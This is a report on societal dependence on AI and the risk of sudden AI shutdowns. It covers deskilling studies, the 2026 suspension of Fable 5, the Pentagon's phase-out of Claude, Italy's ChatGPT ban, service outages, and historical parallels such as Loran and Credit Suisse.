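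Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover, and their supplement gives about 2,000 time units for skill to rise from zero to 50%. But their equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The same equation takes about 130 units of full delegation to lower skill from 50% to 1%, so the recovery is faster than that part of the decline. In the model, people stay unskilled mainly because they keep delegating while the AI is available, and a shutdown would end that. The model therefore supports the claim that recovery would start slowly and painfully, but not that the loss would be permanent.

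The supporting data are thin. Park and colleagues took one published result from each of four fields and chose the forgetting rate that reproduced it, so the model was almost certain to fit. If the losses continued at the same pace, pilots would lose about 2% of their skill a year, users of satellite navigation 11%, and doctors who look for polyps 65%. The hospital's 10% falls within this range, but the range is too wide to confirm it. The figure for pilots also assumes that because 38% of them failed a set of simulator tasks, the average pilot had lost 38% of the skill.

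A larger fit used 102 school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model matched the scores closely with three parameters. But internet use is not delegation to AI, and scores may have fallen for other reasons. Park and colleagues concede that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

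### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The 65% figure comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of skill loss among experienced workers. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot polyps in live video of the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the AI, the date of the appointment determined whether it was on.

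The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

The patients may have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

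That suspicion also fits the results from days when the AI was on, when the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But detection would also fall both with and without AI if the new patients had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the biggest falls, which could partly be because their starting rates were high by chance.

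A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The difference between the periods before and after AI was not significant for either group once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

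This trial could also have missed a loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the study could have hidden a decline. The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. Because each doctor's last phase covered up to 260 procedures, a bad first week would barely affect the average.

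Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, so they may have become less attentive on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had lost it permanently and had time to readjust. If so, the problem is a temporary lapse rather than a lost skill, and a buffer period of a few weeks could give a hospital's doctors enough time to readjust.

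Evidence from the rest of medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study gave direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

### Learners are a different case

Most experiments test people who are still learning, so they show whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, not whether experts lose one.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI access averaged 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they take over from a faulty AI.

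*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments resembling a small-scale termination shock. Participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for the answers. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 585, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the remaining gap may reflect lost patience.

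Two other experiments did not find that access to AI lowered students' test scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 students learning mathematical proof got an AI tutor either earlier or later in the course. Earlier access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points but made no significant difference to exam scores.

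The largest losses come from a much longer study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which tracked 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. Within six months of starting to use AI, students' monthly exam scores fell by 20% compared with those of students who never used it. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, but the full loss took about two years to appear, so hour-long experiments could easily miss it. However, the students chose when to start, and some may have turned to AI because they had already begun to lose interest in school. They also reported their start dates themselves, from memory or from their account records.

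How people use AI seems to explain part of the disagreement. About 80% of the Chinese users finished their homework so fast that they had probably let the AI do it, while users who spent as long on it as everyone else lost little. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split among programmers. Those who asked for explanations, or worked to understand the code they received, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, depending on their approach, while those who relied on the AI to write or fix it averaged between 24% and 39%. In both studies people chose their own approach, so the more diligent ones may have done better anyway.

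Evidence on people at work is just as mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. If that pattern holds generally, hospitals should worry more about planners they have yet to train than about their current ones.

### Missing recruits and unfamiliar code

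*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its peak in late 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell 16% relative to other jobs, even after the researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT but does not prove that AI caused the fall. Whatever the cause, firms that hire few beginners now will have few experienced developers in fifteen years, and testing their current staff would not reveal this coming shortage.

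People who build a system with AI can lack knowledge of it from the start. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI. The AI group's programs scored higher, 89% to 69%, but right after the session only 48% of that group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Few programmers need to remember exact lines, so maintenance is a better test. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people who had built software with unrestricted AI failed 77% of later maintenance tasks without AI, compared with 39% for a group whose AI had guided them through the work.

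Working programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that they more often lost track of what their code should do when they used AI. They also reported reading less documentation and talking through fewer problems with colleagues, two ways that knowledge of a system spreads beyond the person who built it. They reported no real change in how often they found and fixed bugs.

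The ability to work without AI could be hardest to restore in an emergency when nobody has ever understood the rules the AI wrote. Hospital staff, for example, would have to work out an AI's scheduling rules from the code while patients waited. A planner who once knew the job but is out of practice may relearn it quickly.

### Whether practice by hand preserves skill

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work, and it helps in Park and colleagues' simulations. With $K$ at 0.9, skill settles at 0.16 if people delegate freely. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks by hand raises it to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raises it to 0.53. Park and colleagues emphasise that the increase to 0.31 is a 92% improvement, but it is still less than a third of full skill. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise.

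These results follow from the assumption that practice builds skill, so they cannot confirm it. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often, which shows that regulators take the loss of skill seriously but not that the extra practice prevents it.

The Polish study is a partial test, though nobody designed it as one. Park and colleagues describe those doctors as using AI continuously for three months, but the doctors did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period (648 of 1,382) without it. If their skill really fell by a fifth in three months despite that much practice, a drill for one week each quarter might achieve very little. If a change in patients caused the fall, the study provides no estimate of how fast skill decays. Either way, it is a poor basis for deciding how much practice people need.

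The evidence is better for changing how AI helps people. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who had unrestricted AI later did worse in mathematics without it, while a version that guided students largely avoided this harm. A hospital could copy this by having planners draft a list before they see the AI's version. But that would take much of the time the AI was meant to save, and it would work only if people could keep pace with the system.

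### The measurement that would settle the question

No study has yet varied how much skilled workers rely on AI over a period of years and then removed the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, identifies how trainees perform unaided after training with AI as the priority for research.

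A decisive trial would randomly assign whole teams to work without AI, with AI all the time, or with AI except for regular weeks without it. After three months, one year and three years, researchers would switch the AI off without warning in a realistic simulation, so that no patient could be harmed. They would measure what each team could deliver each day until it recovered. The teams would have to include people hired since the AI arrived, and the test would have to cover rare emergencies as well as routine work.

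Every team would also need to be tested on the same cases. Live patients vary too much from month to month, and a single day has too few of them to measure a team's performance. A study would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, even before allowing for differences between doctors. A set of recorded examinations with known answers would avoid both problems.

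Comparing teams that always had AI with teams that never did, on their first day without it, would show how much of the ability to work without AI the first group had lost. The time that group took to catch up would show whether it could recover within the buffer period. If the loss were no bigger after three years than after three months, a hospital could measure it once and keep enough spare staff to cover it, but if it were still growing, the hospital would have to keep testing for as long as it used the AI.

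## What has happened when AI and other digital services stopped suddenly

Without such a trial, the nearest evidence comes from stops that were not designed as experiments. Since 2023, governments have blocked AI models, a very large customer has stopped using one, and chatbots and other digital services have failed for hours or days. By analogy with SRM, a stop does its full damage only if the fallback gap is large and the stop is both sudden and longer than the buffer period. Each AI case so far has lacked at least one of these conditions, so these cases are better evidence of how people cope than of how bad a termination shock could be.

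### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale, while only a few trusted cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

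The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including users the order didn't cover. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that a selective block was impractical because customers share one cloud service.

The stop was immediate, but the gap it left was probably small. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but what they had used until the previous Tuesday was still on sale, including the less capable Opus 4.8. Nobody appears to have measured what customers lost or which models they switched to.

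Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, four days before it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to organisations with government approval.

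In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that prompted the order. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Eighteen days is quick for finding, repairing and retesting a fault in a model, but far too slow for the imagined hospital, where staff would lose track of the beds within a few days.

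The government's reason for stopping Fable 5 may also have applied to most of its substitutes. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration attack in the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, most of the substitutes stayed available only because the government did not apply the same standard to them.

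### Seven months to leave Claude

The US Defense Department had depended on Claude for much longer. According to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, Claude was the first AI model the military approved for classified networks. Staff used it to search large datasets and write software, and it was part of Maven, a system Palantir built for intelligence analysis and targeting.

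In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon chose to stop using the products and allowed time to phase them out.

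Replacing the model was easier than adapting the work that depended on it. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping the model on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models, revise how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the replacements behaved as expected (Defense One, 2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because its developers had created many of the prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs a military contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

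Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed because they were still building automated workflows with Claude or expected the dispute to end. Reuters' sources said the military had relied on Claude during the conflict with Iran and was still using it after the blacklisting. Sourbut predicted this kind of resistance from people who would be worse off if a system were unplugged.

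Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on 2 September. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The whole process took about seven months, so either Saunders' estimate was too pessimistic or the department shortened its usual checks.

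It is harder to say whether the work suffered, because the people who vouch for the result all have a stake in it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations. But in March a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

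The department mostly switched from one AI to others, so the episode is weak evidence about whether its staff could do the work themselves. It does show that an organisation can replace a deeply embedded model within months if rivals sell good substitutes.

The two American cases also fit part of the pessimists' argument, because the exit was slower where dependence was deeper. The government had Fable 5 switched off in an evening, three days after its release, but gave itself six months to stop using Claude, even though it had officially called Claude a security risk. This evidence is only suggestive, since the reasons for the two orders differed.

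### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, four months after its release. The ban lasted about four weeks. Economists compared programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger analysis of more than 36,000 users. They found no systematic change in experienced programmers' total output over the first four working days, and only small declines in routine tasks such as debugging. Less experienced programmers did slightly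 more work than before, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Without ChatGPT, productivity fell by 6.4%, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge the effect, because developers work in repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

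The 6.4% loss is an average over everyone on GitHub, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so the fallback gap for those who relied on it could be larger. If only a quarter of GitHub users had relied on ChatGPT, their average loss would have been about 26%. The ban was also easy to get around. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard, and anyone could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network. But Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they had little effect on the estimates.

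### A few hours without an AI supplier

Outages are far more common than bans. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet companies since January 2025. Among the 17 companies that make their own large models, 709 disruptions affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, averaging about three and a half hours. At least one of these companies was having such a disruption about 14% of the time.

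Wu then looked at cryptocurrency traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when traders release a new program and when their existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, about a third fewer traders than normal released a new program. The number was still about a third below normal two days later, then appeared to rise above normal on the third day as delayed work came through. Over the four days, releases were down by about 15%, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 31%.

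The programs already in use kept trading. They have to act within milliseconds, and a request to a large AI model takes seconds, so traders use AI to write the programs but not to run them. The effect of an outage on an AI control system likewise depends on whether the AI runs the system or only wrote its software. If the AI drew up each of the hospital's lists itself, an outage would stop the lists, but if the hospital had used AI only to write ordinary scheduling software, the next day's list would still appear and only improvements to the software would be delayed.

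Recovery can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on 23 July that began when a supplier's network maintenance failed. Service started to recover after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then disrupted the network again, and full recovery took nearly seven hours. Misconfigured defences of the same kind had caused a smaller ChatGPT fault in September 2025. OpenAI estimated that up to 20% of page loads failed to show responses over about three hours during that fault. A hospital planning for an outage would need to allow extra time in case service fails again during recovery.

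People may also be less careful once the AI returns. *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains*, by Xu, Velez and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants whose AI had failed partway through were more likely to accept its wrong answers afterwards. If hospital staff reacted the same way, some of the harm would come after the outage, when managers thought the problem was over.

### When a failure reaches hospitals and airlines

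The clearest case of a sudden stop in essential services came on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. It took about ten days to bring back 99% of the affected computers.

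Tully and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and found disrupted services at 759 of them, about a third. More than half of the disrupted services returned within six hours. The researchers could not tell from the scans whether any patients were harmed. CrowdStrike objected that they had not confirmed which hospitals used its software.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its losses at $500 million, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. Delta's crew-tracking system could not process the huge backlog of changes, so the airline struggled to match crews to aircraft even after its computers were working again. The imagined hospital could have the same trouble, because a scheduler that restarted after a day would hold an outdated record of every bed, nurse and patient, and somebody would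 have to correct it before the new lists were safe to use.

Amazon Web Services had a large outage on 20 October 2025, when two of its automated processes clashed and erased the internet address of a database in Virginia. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but other services that relied on it did not fully recover until about 15 hours after the outage began. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain and the American payment app Venmo were among those who lost access.

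AI services have the same weakness. Failures at cloud companies caused 27% of the AI disruptions in Wu's registry that have a published cause, more than any other cause. That figure is uncertain because 95% of the companies' reports give no cause.

### Losing the substitutes too

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and Gemini users also reported problems (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*). Some customers came close to losing their main AI supplier and their backups at the same time. Anthropic reported errors in three of its models at once, so customers could no longer rely on switching to another Claude model, which had worked in June.

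ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* says the companies resolved the problems within two to three hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners". SpaceXAI did not name these partners, so the apology does not establish that one data centre caused all the outages. Some requests still succeeded, and customers still had many smaller suppliers.

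Substitutes can also fail because too many people turn to them. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity after a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude failed at about the same time, though its error message did not point to overload.

Suppose, for example, that three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 hospitals, and each could handle a quarter more than its usual load. If the largest failed, the other two could take on only about 12 of its 50 hospitals. An official who ordered the largest supplier to stop would cause the same shortage, even if the other two had perfectly safe models.

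### What a short stop leaves out

Nobody has published the share of function lost as a percentage for most of these cases, so the table describes it in words.

| Case | Function lost | Notice | Duration | Substitutes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic's two newest models | None | About 18 days | Older Claude models and rivals | No measurement |
| Defense Department and Claude, 2026 | All work done with Claude, in stages | 180 days | About seven months to phase out | Rival models, some manual work | Complaints of lost productivity, no measurement |
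| Italian ban, 2023 | One chatbot | Almost none | About four weeks | Copilot, Claude, Bard, private networks | Programmers' productivity down 6.4% |
| Outages in Wu's study, 2025–26 | One or more suppliers' coding tools | None | Eight hours in the main estimate | Other suppliers | 15% fewer new trading programs over four days |
| Overlapping AI outages, September 2026 | Parts of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | None | Two to three hours or slightly more | Smaller suppliers | No measurement |
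| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | None | Hours to ten days | Paper and manual work | Disruption at 759 hospitals, 7,000 Delta flights cancelled |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | Many services in one region | None | About 15 hours | Other regions, for customers who had prepared | Banks and payment apps unavailable |

No AI case in the table combined a sudden stop, a long outage and a large loss. The longest sudden stops removed one company's products while its rivals' products kept working, and the broadest were short, ending before midday in California. CrowdStrike's failure came closest to meeting all three conditions, but it was fixed by restarting the same computers, which would not help if someone had stopped an AI system because it was dangerous.

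Multiplying the damage from a short stop would probably underestimate the damage from a long one. During a stop of a few hours, people can postpone work and catch up later, as the Ethereum traders seem to have done. Hospital staff can work late for two nights but not for two months, and a patient whose operation moves from Tuesday to Thursday is in much less danger than one who waits until the autumn.

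But people also adapt, so later weeks could be easier than the first. The Defense Department's staff learned to use other models, and the doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial may have readjusted to working without AI. An outage of a few hours mostly affects people before they have found a substitute or reorganised their work.

The staff in these cases had also mostly learned their jobs before they had AI. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working faster when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods. This is encouraging for a hospital whose planners learn from the AI's schedules, but less so for one whose later recruits have never drawn up a schedule themselves.

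## What satellite navigation, banks, reactors and power grids show about dependence

Older infrastructure has a much longer record of outages and shutdowns than AI does. Societies have relied for decades on satellite signals, large banks, nuclear reactors, power grids and imported gas, and have sometimes lost them or had to give them up.

### How people become stuck with a technology

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how people can settle on the worse of two technologies when each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In one version of the model, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technology B is worth 4 to its first user but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares an A that has users with a B that has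 none, so everybody chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it instead.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that B's owner could foresee the profits and sell it below cost until it caught on. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better. The objection is also weaker for fallbacks such as the planners' ability to work by hand. A company might subsidise a rival to the imagined hospital's AI scheduler, but nobody owns the planners' ability, so nobody would profit from promoting it.

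The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, described how a technological system gains inertia that is hard to overcome as manufacturers invest in machines for it, universities teach it and engineers build careers on it. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that Hughes called this "technological momentum". This momentum need not last. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to mature systems that people reorganise, fight over or let decline.

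*Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) added the role of governments. Carmakers, cement firms and motorists' clubs lobbied for roads, and the new roads made cars more useful, which strengthened the lobby. Regulators made investment in power stations almost free of risk. Fossil fuels could therefore remain in use even where a cleaner alternative would have saved money. Unruh thinks this lock-in is persistent but not permanent, though he argued in a 2002 sequel that escaping it may take a force from outside the system.

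Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, see similar forces in AI. Data centres and supply chains are expensive to change once built, and courses, industry standards and research priorities form around the dominant kind of model.

These theories explain why people keep a technology, but not how much they would lose if it vanished overnight. Most of the world's railways are locked in to a track width that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal wagons, but a track width cannot suddenly stop working. Lock-in leads to termination shock only if the service can stop and the fallback has deteriorated in the meantime.

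### Satellite navigation and the backup that closed

The United States opened its satellite navigation system, GPS, to private users in 1983. O'Connor and Gallaher (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, found that most of the economic benefits came after 2010, when smartphones and fast mobile networks had spread. The signal was free and reliable, so companies used it for things nobody had planned, such as timing high-speed financial trades. Some industries adopted it only because it was convenient and may since have abandoned their older methods.

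Britain has the most detailed official estimates of what a satellite navigation outage would cost. According to the UK government's *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023), satellite navigation is worth £13.6 billion a year to the country, or about £262 million a week. A week-long outage would cost an estimated £7.6 billion, 29 times what the country gains from the signals in a normal week.

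The two figures differ so much because they use different baselines. The benefit figure compares Britain with an imaginary country that never adopted satellite navigation and uses something else. The loss figure compares an outage with an ordinary day in the real country, where the study describes the equipment and skills for older methods as "degraded or lost". Tracking emergency vehicles and staff by satellite is worth £110 million a year, but losing it for one week would cost nearly £2 billion, mostly in extra staff and slower responses. Losing a service can therefore cost far more than the service is worth in a year, and this difference is the fallback gap expressed in money.

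Losses from a week without satellite navigation would vary widely between industries. Stock exchanges and high-speed traders would lose nothing, because they own precise clocks that keep time without the satellites, and European rules require them to timestamp trades accurately. Aviation would lose only £4 million, since crewed aircraft carry other navigation equipment. Ports would lose £1.3 billion, because their automatic cranes have no alternative and would shut down.

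The first 24 hours would cost £1.4 billion, against an average of £1.1 billion a day over the week. These estimates suggest that a long stop does less damage per day than a short one, whereas the previous section suggested it was likely to do more. O'Connor and Gallaher estimate that a 30-day outage in the United States would cost $30.3 billion, though they recommend treating their figures as rough orders of magnitude. They expect a mixed pattern. Ports would suffer most in the first few days and then gradually recover, although unloaded containers would keep piling up, while mobile networks would slowly get worse.

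The British study also shows how growing use can cancel out better preparation. Between its 2017 and 2021 editions, improved backup clocks and other precautions cut the estimated loss by £1,171 million, but more users and devices raised it by £1,174 million.

Many of these uses already had a fallback. Loran, a network of powerful ground transmitters dating from the Second World War, let ships and aircraft find their position by radio, and its signals are much harder to jam than those from satellites. Engineers had designed a more precise version, eLoran. In 2006 an expert panel led by Bradford Parkinson, a principal designer of GPS, unanimously recommended keeping eLoran as the national backup for 20 years, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

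The government closed Loran anyway. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, an official history, recounts that President Obama declared it obsolete in May 2009. Congress allowed the closure on condition that the Coast Guard certified that ships would stay safe and the Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need Loran as a backup. Both did, and most of the transmitters stopped broadcasting on 8 February 2010. That October, Congress ordered a study of whether GPS needed a national backup.

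FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a critical commentary, reported that closing Loran-C was supposed to save $190 million, but questioned that figure because it left out the cost of demolition. In *Coast Guard terminates LORAN-C signal*, the Coast Guard argued that Loran was antiquated and that only a small percentage of the population used it. But few people use a backup while the main system works, so low use was a poor reason to conclude that nobody would need it.

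In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring a land-based backup for GPS timing, but only if Congress also funded it. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee was still examining the options in June 2026. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept their Loran systems, according to the same magazine's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

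Britain is now rebuilding eLoran. In November 2025 it announced £155 million for more resilient navigation and timing, including £71 million to begin work on a national system. *eLoran Programme* (2025), a planning notice for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, set targets of a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030, but stated that these dates were not a firm commitment.

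Even a limited backup could be worth having. A 2017 study quoted in the RNT Foundation's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) put the cost of a basic three-mast eLoran system at around £50 million over 15 years. If the system prevented only a tenth of the loss from a week's outage, it would save £764 million. It would then pay for itself if the chance of such an outage during those 15 years were above about 6.5%. Users would also have to buy receivers, which would raise the threshold.

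Individual users have too little reason to pay for backups themselves. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure, because a firm that buys a backup pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a port that kept its cranes working through an outage would also protect shops and factories that had paid nothing towards the backup.

A complete loss of satellite navigation has never happened, so nobody knows how accurate these estimates are. Europe's Galileo system did fail for nearly a week in July 2019, and most people noticed nothing because their receivers used GPS instead. That is good evidence that having several suppliers helps, but a severe solar storm could disrupt all of their systems.

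### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because payments, wages and loans depended on them. Regulators then required the biggest banks to prepare for failure. Under a resolution plan, the authorities take control of a failing bank over a weekend, cancel its existing shares and turn some of its bonds into new ones. The bank opens on Monday with new capital, and its customers can still pay their bills. In the terms used for AI, the plan separates the service, which must continue, from the company that provides it.

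Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, along with an emergency plan to keep the bank's domestic business running if the rest collapsed. Clients withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, and in March 2023 the withdrawals became a run. On 19 March the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank lent as much as 168 billion francs to keep Credit Suisse going.

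The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that winding up the bank under the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The authorities understood how a purchase would work, but no country had ever put a bank of that global importance through resolution. Markets were already nervous after Silicon Valley Bank failed nine days earlier, and it was unclear how American securities law would treat the conversion of the bonds.

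The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, reviewed the episode later in 2023 and concluded that the plan could have worked. If that is right, Credit Suisse had a usable fallback that the authorities did not trust enough to use. Its planners could rehearse meetings and check documents, but had no way to test how frightened investors would react. A hospital board might also hesitate to use its fallback if its planners had practised only on paper.

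The sale of Credit Suisse to UBS had its own drawbacks. The authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds as part of the sale. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and the regulator appealed. UBS's balance sheet is now about twice the size of Switzerland's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to buy it. If one AI supplier took over another to rescue its customers, those customers would similarly have fewer places to go after the next failure.

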